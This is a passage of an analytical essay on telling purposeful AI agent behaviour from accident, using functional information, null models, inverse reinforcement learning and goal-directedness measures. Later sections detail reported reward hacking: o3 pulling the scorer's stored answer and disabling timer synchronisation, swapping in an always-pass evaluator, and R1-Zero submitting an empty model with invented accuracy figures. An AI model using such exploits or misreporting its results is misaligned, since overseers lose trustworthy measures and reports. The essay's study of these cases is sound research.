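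Describing the loop takes about 13 bits, with about 3.3 bits (log2 10) to name the action and about 10 bits (log2 1,000) to give the number of repetitions. This leaves out the instruction to repeat, which takes the same few bits for any loop. Doubling the number of repetitions adds only one bit, so Funnel's run of 254 identical queries takes only about one bit more to describe than its run of 113.

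The random run has no pattern, so a description has to list every action:

1,000 × log2 10 ≈ 3,322 bits

A random draw will rarely be a loop, because a loop has a short description and there are few short descriptions. There are 10^1000 possible runs, or about 2^3322, but fewer than 2^3312 descriptions shorter than 3,312 bits, so at most about one run in a thousand has a description that saves ten bits.

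Description length is therefore greatest for pure noise, which makes it useless as a measure of design. It is also hard to determine for a real run, because no program can compute the shortest description of every sequence, and a file compressor gives only an upper limit.

### Functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak proposed a different measure in 2003, for RNA molecules that bind a particular target. He and his coauthors later extended it to text and computer programs (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*). They define functional information as

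I(E) = −log2 F(E)

F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a stated function to at least degree E. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit of functional information.

One of their examples is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire department to a house on Main Street. "FIREONMAIN" would probably work, and so might some misspelled versions, but gibberish of the same length would not. Their guess is that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible sequences would work, which gives about 37 bits.

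If every configuration reaches degree E, the functional information is 0. If only one does, the functional information is at its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible configurations. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an RNA molecule ten units long. There are only 4^10 such molecules, so none can have more than 20 bits. For comparison, *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026), which applies the formula to materials, cites values of about 30 to 80 bits for RNA molecules that bind a target.

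Hazen and colleagues write that functional information is undefined if no configuration can perform the function, "no matter how structurally intricate" a configuration is. If the function of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's crime report from the vending test was to make the FBI recover the fees, the report's functional information is undefined. The simulation could not send a reply from the FBI, so no wording would have worked. Persuading a real FBI office to act is a different function and needs its own test.

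Suppose a programming mistake in our simple agent's test awards one point for six particular actions in a particular order, and zero for anything else. That sequence is an exploit, meaning behavior that raises the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

| Run | Length | Description length | Functional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that scores 0 | 1,000 steps | 13 bits | 0 bits |
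| Random run that scores 0 | 1,000 steps | 3,322 bits | 0 bits |
| Exploit that scores 1 | 6 steps | 20 bits | 20 bits |

Every possible run scores at least 0, so F(0) = 1, and the loop and the random run both have −log2 1 = 0 bits of functional information, even though the random run takes 250 times as many bits to describe. Only one six-step run in a million scores a point, so the exploit has log2 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits of functional information.

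The exploit's two figures agree because only one sequence works. If the six actions were all different and worked in any order, 720 sequences would score the point, and the functional information would fall to about 10.4 bits. Describing the sequence the agent used would still take 20 bits, but about half of them would specify an order that didn't matter.

### Finding the exploit by accident

Suppose the exploit works anywhere in a run, as long as the six actions are consecutive. A random run of 1,000 steps has 995 places where the sequence could begin, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so about one such run in 1,000 contains the exploit. Success somewhere in a run of that length therefore amounts to only about 10 bits.

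| Length of run | Bits needed to describe a random run | Chance that it contains the exploit | Functional information of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits |
| 100 | 332 | 1 in 10,500 | 13.4 bits |
| 1,000 | 3,322 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 10,000 | 33,219 | 1 in 100 | 6.7 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 63% | 0.7 bits |

An agent that wanders for a thousand steps and scores the point along the way gives weaker evidence of optimization than one that goes straight to it, even though the wandering run looks far more elaborate.

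How quickly the evidence weakens depends on the exploit. If the six actions must come first in the run, later steps make no difference and success always provides 20 bits of evidence. Similarly, Hazen and colleagues note that a message beginning "FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST" would summon the fire department whatever letters followed. But if other actions can come in between, a random run takes about ten steps on average to hit each required action, or sixty in total. Practically every random run of 1,000 steps would then succeed, so success would provide almost no evidence. Many real tasks are probably closer to this case, since an agent can open a file, do something irrelevant, and edit the file later.

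Real programs show a similar effect. Hazen and colleagues generated random programs on Avida, a platform for studying evolution with small programs. About one in 1,000 programs of roughly a hundred instructions could do at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so that ability amounts to about 10 bits at that length. Shorter programs were less likely to work by chance, and none with four instructions did.

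A long run can have more functional information than a short one. If each of 1,000 steps had to be exactly right, success would have the full 3,322 bits. But that figure requires evidence that each step had to be right, which the number of steps doesn't provide.

Ten bits multiply the odds in favor of optimization by at most about 1,000. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is looking for the exploit and always finds it, while the rest act at random. Seeing the exploit in a six-step run raises the probability that the agent was looking for it to about 99%, but seeing it somewhere in a 1,000-step run raises that probability to only about 9%.

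The assumption that a purposeful agent always succeeds matters here. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies essentially the same formula to any process that steers toward preferred outcomes, and treats a high value as strong evidence of optimization. One commenter objected that the formula gives only the probability of doing this well *without* optimization. If every real optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit success is evidence against an optimizer. The objection is fair, because functional information gives only the denominator of the ratio used to judge evidence of selection.

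### An idle vending agent

The worst of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs in Vending-Bench ended with $476 and no sales. Backlund and Petersson report the figure without comparing it with an agent that does nothing, but the arithmetic is simple:

$500 − 12 × $2 = $476

An idle agent would have had exactly $476 left after twelve daily fees. Gemini 1.5 Flash's worst run also ended with $476 and no sales, which is consistent with paying the same twelve fees.

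If the function is making money, then, the Sonnet run has no functional information compared with an idle agent. Comparing it with random actions would hardly change the result. To buy anything, an agent has to email a supplier the products, quantities, delivery address and account number, and random actions would almost never produce such an email. Nearly every random run would therefore spend money only on the fees that an idle agent also pays.

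Backlund and Petersson say that Sonnet's shortest run, which seems to be this one, lasted about 18 simulated days. An idle agent that paid the daily fee for that long would have had $464, which is $12 less than Sonnet had. They do not explain the difference. With no sales, Sonnet had no obvious way to earn $12, so the difference probably comes from how the simulation counted days or charged fees, which would have benefited an idle agent equally.

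In Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent emailed a supplier called Patrick at message 1,460 to order 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each, for a total of $117. It noted that 46 units remained and that it sold six or seven a day, rising to eight to ten at weekends. Claude 3.5 Haiku's demand for $30,926.50, also message 1,460 of its run, is much more dramatic. Both emails contain correct sums and follow from what came before, but the Red Bull order also fits facts outside the email, including the weekend peak that the designers had built into the simulation. Sales depended on getting the product, the supplier and the restocking right together, so an agent acting at random would rarely have made that profit, though nobody has calculated how rarely.

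The comparison with an idle agent has to cover the same number of days. An idle agent would start with $500 and have nothing left after 250 days, so a final balance of $300 could be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on how long the run lasted.

An agent can also pass a test by doing nothing. τ-bench tests agents that serve customers of a simulated airline or shop, mainly by checking whether the database ends up in the right state. Some tasks require no change to the database, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passed 5 of 115 shop tasks. On tasks that an idle agent passes, a pass after ninety elaborate steps scores 0 bits relative to that agent.

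### Choosing a null model

A null model describes what would happen without optimization for the function. Examples include the idle agent and an agent that picks every action at random. Hazen and colleagues similarly treat all sequences as equally likely, though they note that the method extends to unequal probabilities.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also use random choice as their null model. They compare how well two hypotheses predict an agent's choices: that it pursues a stated goal with some degree of skill, and that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and moves toward it 80% of the time. The goal hypothesis then predicts the mouse's moves better than the random one by about 0.28 bits per choice. If the mouse always moves toward the cheese, the advantage is 1 bit.

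By the same formula, a mouse that always ran left would score 0 for seeking cheese, even though its behavior is perfectly predictable, because the position of the cheese makes no difference to it. The measure is also 0 for any goal that the agent's actions cannot affect. (It gives full marks to a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese, because it measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, whether good or bad.)

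For a language model, random choice is usually a poor null model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and that about ten of them would make sense at any point. The chance that 200 random tokens form a readable email is then

(10 / 100,000)^200 = 10^-800

Readability alone therefore accounts for about 2,700 bits. Haiku's threats, the Red Bull order and a soup recipe would all receive these bits, which are evidence of optimization for writing plausible text, not for getting a refund.

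A better null model is the same language model in the same situation, without any optimization for the suspected function. F(E) then becomes the probability that this model would reach at least degree E. Suppose the six actions in the exploit are an ordinary routine, such as opening a file, editing it and running it. The model begins the routine at one step in ten, and at each point after that it continues half of the time. The chance that the exploit begins at a given step is then

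0.1 × 0.5^5 ≈ 1 in 320

About 95% of 1,000-step runs would contain the exploit by accident, so success would amount to less than 0.1 bits instead of 10. For much the same reason, treating the steps of a run as independent had made streaks of errors look far too surprising.

A realistic null model can also strengthen the case for optimization. If the AI model would normally take each of the six actions only 1% of the time, the six-step exploit is worth 40 bits, twice as many as when measured against random actions.

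The choice of null model also determines which optimization the figure measures. In Yudkowsky's example, Deep Blue's programmers built the chess computer once, but the program had to search for good moves in every game. Similarly, comparing an agent with an untrained network counts everything training did, while comparing it with the trained model's usual behavior counts only what was special about this run. Anyone who suspects that an agent was pursuing something during a particular run needs the second comparison.

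The null model is harder to obtain. A version of the model from before the relevant training could serve, but it will differ in other ways too, including general skill. Rare behavior also takes many runs to measure. If an exploit never appears in 100 runs of the null model, its true rate could still be about 3% (the usual 95% upper limit), so the comparison supports only about 5 bits. Supporting 20 bits by counting alone would take about three million runs, and most runs of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours each.

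Even a rough comparison with a null model is better than none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming, where a system covertly pursues its own goals, with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language. It calls for appropriate control conditions and less reliance on anecdotes. A startling run with no null model is an anecdote, because nobody knows how often an agent without the suspected goal would have produced something similar.

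### When the fraction is unknown

Functional information has a simple formula, but F is usually hard to find. Hazen and colleagues point out that an exact value requires both a list of all possible configurations and the degree of function of each. One can list every ten-letter message, but it is hard to measure how fire departments would respond to them all. One can measure how well a given RNA molecule binds, but not test each of 10^14 molecules. With agent runs, it is hard to measure how well each run performs the function, and there are too many possible runs to test them all.

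Wong and colleagues say that the calculation is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems. Even when one solution is known, others may work equally well. Overlooking them makes F too small and the functional information too large, which exaggerates the evidence for design. If 49 other six-step sequences also triggered the exploit, the functional information would be about 14 bits, not 20.

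The answer also depends on the reference set, the possibilities counted in the fraction's denominator. If we gave the simple agent ninety extra actions that did nothing, the exploit would measure 40 bits against random choice instead of 20, even though the agent behaved exactly the same. Wong and colleagues reasonably argue that functional information is not subjective, because one can specify the function and the environment objectively. But two people can each specify a reference set clearly and still get different answers. A figure in bits means little unless it is reported with its reference set and null model.

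These difficulties matter much less for a run that achieved nothing. When a run gets the lowest possible score, every alternative does at least as well, so F is 1 and the functional information is 0 whatever the reference set or null model. The agent with the date bug got a reward of 0, so its functional information is 0 and no estimate is needed.

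## Choosing the function before reading the behavior

The zero score shows only that the clock investigation did not serve the reward. Someone who still suspects it had a purpose can propose that its function was to document clock drift, and by that standard the run did very well. But as Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, one can construct such a goal for any system, even an agent that types at random, by rewarding it for doing exactly what it did.

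### A goal for every run

Researchers ran into this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from what the agent does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards for which a given behavior is optimal, and found that there are many. They always include a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviors are equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that best separates the observed behavior from the alternatives. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favors rewards that are zero in all but a few states.

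These rules assume that the agent behaves optimally, which is a poor assumption about an agent that fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior, well or badly. A pair fits the observed behavior π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that any reward fits any behavior when paired with some planner, because p can be a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

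Claude 3.5 Haiku's letters to its supplier therefore fit all of these accounts, the last three of which follow Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions:

| Reward | Planner | Account of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a refund | Clumsy | Haiku wanted its money back and went about it badly |
| Zero for everything | Always writes these letters | Haiku wanted nothing |
| 1 for each action Haiku took, 0 for any other | Picks the highest reward | Haiku wanted to write exactly these letters |
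| −1 for each action Haiku took, 0 for any other | Picks the lowest reward | Haiku hated writing these letters and always did what it hated most |

The natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help if simplicity means a short description length. Any pair that fits is enough to reconstruct the behavior, so its description can't be much shorter than the behavior's own. The three odd accounts consist of the behavior plus a few bits, which puts them among the simplest available. A sensible account has to spell out the agent's wants and its particular weaknesses, and they expect that to take more bits. Its exact opposite, an agent that wants to *avoid* a refund and gets everything backwards, takes hardly any more. (All this presumes a reasonable language for writing the descriptions, and nobody has a settled definition of one.)

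Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what an agent values requires assumptions that its behavior can't supply. A common assumption is that agents mostly choose well and make random slips. They note that this method gives wrong results when an agent repeats a bad choice, which makes it particularly bad for interpreting loops. If each of the 254 identical queries at Funnel had been an independent slip with a probability of one half, the series would have had a probability of 2^−254. Because that is so unlikely, the method would favor the explanation that the agent valued the query for its own sake. Assuming that the queries were independent is the same mistake as assuming that the steps of an error cascade are.

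There was a similar debate over whether very capable AI systems must pursue goals. According to coherence arguments, whatever you care about, you do best to give outcomes consistent numerical values and maximize their expected sum. Some people concluded that a capable system would be goal-directed. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behavior maximizes expected utility for some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his objection with a creature that just twitches. Plenty of behavior is not goal-directed, so a system can maximize some utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

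*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. I think the connection appears when utility depends only on results. An agent might pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. It then has the apple it started with and three fewer cents, which is a success only under a utility function that assigns value to the swapping itself.

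### Why a fitted goal explains nothing

A fitted goal seems to score very well on the ratio for judging evidence of selection. The simple agent chooses among ten actions at each of six steps, so if it acts at random, the run it produced had a probability of one in a million. If its goal was to produce exactly that run, the probability was 1, so the ratio appears to favor the goal by a factor of a million.

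But there are a million goals of this kind, one for each possible run, and nobody had a reason to favor this one beforehand. If we spread our belief evenly over them, the hypothesis that the agent wanted *some* exact run gives the observed run a probability of

1,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × (1/1,000,000) = 1/1,000,000

where the first fraction is the belief in each goal, and the second is the chance that a run picked without looking matches it. That is a roundabout way of writing one in a million, the same as for random actions, so the ratio is 1. Had someone written the six actions on a piece of paper before the run, the factor of a million would have been real evidence.

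### Plausible stories in biology

Biologists argued for a long time about the same fault. Any dome on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet. At St. Mark's in Venice, artists filled each spandrel with a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the space for the picture. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused many of their colleagues of making this mistake. In their view, these "adaptationists" split an organism into traits, made up a story about what each was for, and accepted the story because it was plausible.

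Biologists once explained the zigzag edges of some clam shells as a way of strengthening the shell, and later as a sieve against large particles. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the later explanation might be right. They objected that when one proposed function failed, biologists only looked for another and never considered that the feature might have no function.

Gould and Lewontin's best example is about bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates much more the first time. Barash's explanation was that a male has most reason to fear a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognized the dummy on later visits, and that one could check by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the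 eggs were laid.

Another team ran a similar experiment on a related species and found that males did not attack their mates. The team suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in their species, so males had to be more careful, and said both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if it cannot fail.

*Adaptationism* (2003) recounts that critics often sum up the charge by comparing adaptive explanations with Kipling's *Just So Stories*. According to an article in Boston Review, adaptationists reply that people who study animal behavior have tested their hypotheses rigorously and learned a great deal by doing so. Mayr (1983) also insisted, in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, that a feature's possible future uses are irrelevant to whether it is an adaptation. By that rule, the failed run does not gain a function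 if an administrator finds the clock-sampling script useful next month.

The bluebirds seem to me to support both sides a little. Barash's hypothesis made a prediction, and the second experiment counted against extending it to the other species. But no result could have counted against the vaguer claim that *some* adaptive story fits. So the remedy is to keep asking about functions, but to commit to one and say what would count against it.

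### Functions that one can name in advance

For an AI agent, the reward used in training is the best candidate for its function. Developers choose the reward, or the procedure that computes it, before the run, so nobody can tailor it to what the agent went on to do. Training also strengthens whatever tends to raise the reward, so we know how a behavior could exist because of its effect on the reward. A proposed function like "documenting clock drift" has neither advantage, unless somebody rewarded it.

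The reward is an imperfect candidate. Outsiders often don't know what it was, and training can produce an agent that aims at something else, like the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. A test score is easier to find out, but it can only have shaped the run if training used a similar score or the agent knew something about it.

Two other candidates are resources, such as money or computing power, and continued operation. Both help with a wide range of goals, so one can look for them without knowing an agent's final goal. MacDermott and colleagues support this by proving that if an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate state as toward the outcome. A goal for next week should therefore be detectable in how the agent tries to affect tomorrow.

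Neither candidate does much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's FBI run, in which the agent made no money and declared its own business dead.

A usable candidate function describes a result that the agent's actions can affect, that many runs would fail to achieve, and that someone who hasn't seen the run can score. A result is still unusable if nobody would have proposed it beforehand, such as "a disk that holds exactly these clock samples and this memo", which the clock run achieved perfectly.

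Even good candidates become weak evidence if one tries enough of them. Suppose that a run without any optimization has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing well on any given candidate. If someone tries k independent candidates, the chance that at least one fits is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

The chance that at least one candidate function reaches a 10-bit fit by luck is about 1% for ten candidates, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. A simple correction is to subtract log2 k from the functional information, where k is the number of candidates. This reduces a 10-bit fit to about 3.3 bits if it was the best of a hundred candidates, and to zero if it was the best of a thousand. The extreme case is the goal of producing exactly the observed six-step run, where correcting for a million candidates removes all 20 bits.

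The hard part is counting the candidate functions honestly. A person who reads a strange log and thinks "it was trying to get money, or get attention, or avoid being shut down" has already tried three, and may have discarded a dozen more without mentioning them.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Once somebody has named a goal, it should be possible to measure how well the agent's choices fit it. The measure that compared a mouse's moves with random ones, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), does this. MacDermott and colleagues define a decision as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing this function" predicts it well. In symbols,

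MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/n_D) ) ]

Here U is the utility function, π is the agent's actual behavior, D is each decision it makes, Pa_D is the information available for that decision, and n_D is the number of options. Π_U is a set of imaginary agents, one for each achievable level of success at U. Each is as random as it can be while still reaching its level, hence the name "maximum entropy". The formula takes how well the best of these imaginary agents predicts the real one and subtracts how well a purely random agent would predict it.

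The imaginary agents matter because a real agent may pursue a goal without being very good at it. Give the mouse a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The imaginary mice then move toward the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is their degree of skill. At β = 0 they move at random, and as β grows they become perfect. For a real mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best match is β = ln 2, about 0.69, which gives exactly 80%. This yields the mouse's advantage of 0.28 bits over random choice:

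0.8 × log2(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log2(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28

The result depends on which goal one names. Suppose someone proposes instead that the mouse wants to be on the left:

| Behavior | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: be on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves toward the cheese | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Moves toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Always moves left | 0 bits | 1 bit |
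| Moves at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A mouse that always moves left gets the maximum score for goal-directedness toward being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough choice of utility functions, any agent that never varies its choices is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. For this reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful. They recommend measuring goal-directedness toward variables other than actions, such as the state of the environment.

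When nobody knows an agent's goal, researchers can also use MEG to search a class of utility functions for the best fit. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to reach a goal region near a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four. Measured against the true goal, goal-directedness fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. But the score for the best-fitting function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as though it was aiming for those squares in particular, which were harder to reach by accident than the whole region. The search had found a goal that was too specific, which made the evidence of goal-directedness look stronger than it was for the true goal.

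MEG gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem mostly by fixing the planner. Its hypothetical agents all make random errors in pursuing the goal, so one can't explain the data with any planner one likes. That is itself an assumption about the agent, and not a good one for an agent stuck in a loop. One of the ambiguities also remains, since a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it.

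MEG also requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, so a log of one strange run isn't enough. The calculation may be too slow for large environments.

### When there is no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a more basic problem. They argue that the definition is too permissive, because some goals make every behavior optimal. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. The same is true if the cheese becomes a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs.

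MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for any goal an agent cannot affect, so all these mice score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviors come out equally goal-directed. I don't find this very damaging if we read the score as an amount of evidence, because a grid without cheese provides none. But it does mean we can't use a score of 0 to rule out a goal. No report to the FBI could have worked in Sonnet's simulation, so we can't learn from that run whether the agent would have adjusted its reports to get results. To find out, we would have to run the agent again in a simulation where some reports work.

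Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want the cheese now or be content to get it later. One can always add another condition to a goal, and behavior that fits the shorter version will often fit the longer one. An experimenter can separate two versions by finding a situation where they would lead to different actions, but can't do this for every version. This rules out a complete description of an agent's goal, but the narrower claim that a run was optimized for a reward someone wrote down doesn't require one.

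They also point out that the calculation becomes intractable when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may run the wrong way as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for agents that bargain with suppliers or work in teams.

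They argue that looking inside a system does not necessarily reveal its goal, because different internals can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then used detectors to try to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. The detectors did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because the detectors may have been unsuited to the job. They conclude that goal-directedness is a fit between a system and the model someone uses to describe it, rather than an objective property one can measure, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

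### Checking behavior against beliefs

An agent can also pursue the stated goal sensibly while being wrong about its situation. If the server's clock really had been drifting, sampling it would have been a reasonable first step in fixing the date bug. But an observer who can attribute any belief to the agent can justify any behavior, just as one who can attribute any goal can, so the observer needs separate evidence that the agent held those beliefs.

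Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get such evidence from inside the network in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, move through grids to a goal square with the whole grid in view. The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent was responding to the task rather than to a quirk of the layout.

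The agent was less consistent when the researchers added a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it toward the key. Someone reading only those runs might think the agent's goal was to collect keys. The researchers suspect a conflict with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

To see how the agent represented the grid, they trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction toward the goal.

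That figure needs to be compared with a null model, because two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good, so some wrong moves will count as good on an incorrect map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where chance matches should be less common, the figure was 37.4%. Overall, the reconstructed map also predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did.

The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed for uncertainty by considering up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the agent plans over several plausible positions. That may be right, but more candidates also give each move more chances to count as optimal, so some improvement was inevitable. A stronger test would change the internal map and see whether the agent's moves change with it. In their preliminary attempts, the moves changed only when they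 edited all of the network's layers at once, not when they edited a single layer.

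## What failures coordinated toward the reward look like

Some agents fail a task but still get an excellent score by using an exploit. Researchers call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Whoever wrote the scorer stated the function before the run, so we can compare each part of the agent's behavior with it. The investigation of the drifting clock fits the scorer poorly, but some other failures fit it closely.

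### A program that borrowed its answer

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by the AI evaluation organization METR, gives a detailed example. METR asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a very fast program for a graphics chip that would turn a list of numbers into running totals. The scorer computed the correct totals, compared them with the program's answer and timed the program.

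When the scorer ran it, o3's program did almost no work. It had four parts:

| Part of the program | What it relies on | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the memory of the code that called it | The scorer has already computed the correct answer and still holds it | Finds an answer that is certain to match |
| Returns that answer | The scorer checks only whether the answers match | Passes the check with almost no calculation |
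| Disables the command that makes the timer wait for the chip | The scorer needs this command to measure the real time | Keeps the measured time close to zero |
| Calculates the totals if it finds no stored answer | Someone may run the program outside the scorer | Still gives an answer there |

A graphics chip works in the background while the main program keeps running, so a timer that doesn't wait for the chip to finish stops too soon. o3's program disabled the waiting command as it loaded, before the scorer could use it. If the program had to calculate the totals itself, it restored the command, waited for the chip once, and disabled the command again before the scorer's next call. In the scorer's measurements, the program appeared correct and took almost no time.

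As with the eye, the details make sense only given the function. Searching the scorer's memory is a strange way to add up numbers, but a good way to find an answer the scorer will accept. The parts depend on one another less than the parts of an eye do. Removing either one would probably leave a high score, because a stored answer comes back quickly even with a working timer, and a broken timer makes an honest program look fast too. This weaker dependence hardly hurts the case, since the fungal proton pump showed that parts can come to depend on one another without selection for the arrangement. The better evidence is that both parts raise the score and an honest program would need neither.

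Nobody has measured how often such a program would turn up by accident. People who attempted METR's tasks provide a rough comparison. They earned more money for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who used this kind of exploit. (People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally did so.)

o3 also repaired an exploit that did not work. In a programming-contest task, it replaced the scorer's evaluator with a substitute that always reported success. The scorer expected to wait for the evaluator's reply, and the substitute did not handle this, so o3 rewrote it to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku's letters to its supplier became less likely to get a refund with each revision, whereas this revision made the exploit work.

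The behavior also recurs, unlike the clock investigation. An earlier version of o3 used exploits in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of METR's tasks and more than 43 times as often on another set. On one task in the second set, it eventually used an exploit in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have used more exploits on the second set because it could read the entire scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

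Many of the attempts failed. In some runs with contest problems, the agent wrongly assumed that its files contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. If so, the habit has a function even when it achieves nothing, just as the heart with a hole in its septum still has the function of pumping blood.

### Exploits in one or two steps

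Other exploits are simple. In another of METR's examples, o3 returned a tiny object of the right type and apparent size, and changed what "equal" meant for that object so that the scorer's check would pass with full marks for correctness, whatever the correct answer was.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task supplied a 50-megabyte log and asked for the identifiers of certain records. An honest solution took about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 took two calls to list the contents of the task folder, notice a file that belonged to the scorer, and copy the identifiers from it.

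In another task, the agent had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, read the program that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the trained model. R1-Zero then submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented accuracy figures that were plausible for the data. Each part of this fake submission satisfied one of the checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also invented an official-looking document, its crime database entry in the vending test, but nothing in that entry could have recovered Sonnet's fees.

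Complexity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure to serve a function. Someone who looked for purposeful failures by picking the longest and strangest logs would miss the two-call exploit. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on tasks with no maximum score, and on other tasks had a language model read the logs for signs of cheating. When METR tried both methods on the same set of runs, both caught the same two exploits, the language model alone caught two others, and the score check alone caught one.

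Short exploits need a careful null model, because an agent can stumble on them. Thaman's automatic rules counted any use of the scorer's files as an exploit. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, three were borderline because the agent had listed the files but never used their contents. Listing a folder is a routine way to start a task, but copying the scorer's answers into the submission is much harder to explain as routine.

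### Whether reward-based training raises the rate

METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores during these tests. If selection gave the exploits a function, it must have done so in training, so models trained with more reinforcement learning should use exploits more often.

Thaman tested 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing damaged sets of files. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero is best compared with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's relied on rewards. V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of work.

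With V3 as the null model, the ratio is

13.9% / 0.6% ≈ 23

or about 4.5 bits. The sample was small, and taking the least favorable end of each rate's 95% confidence interval brings the ratio down to about 4. Thaman also cautions that the two models differ in their entire later training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards. Greater ability is an unlikely explanation, though. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8% for V3 and 81.2% for R1-Zero), and Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most of all 13 models without a single detected exploit.

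The result for Opus 4.5 also shows that reward-based training does not always lead to frequent exploits. Thaman describes such training as only one component of the broader process that produced the Claude 4.5 models, and that broader process may have suppressed the exploits.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models, in which developers had trained the second model from the first using rewards for reasoning. They used eight settings, five of which involved no coding:

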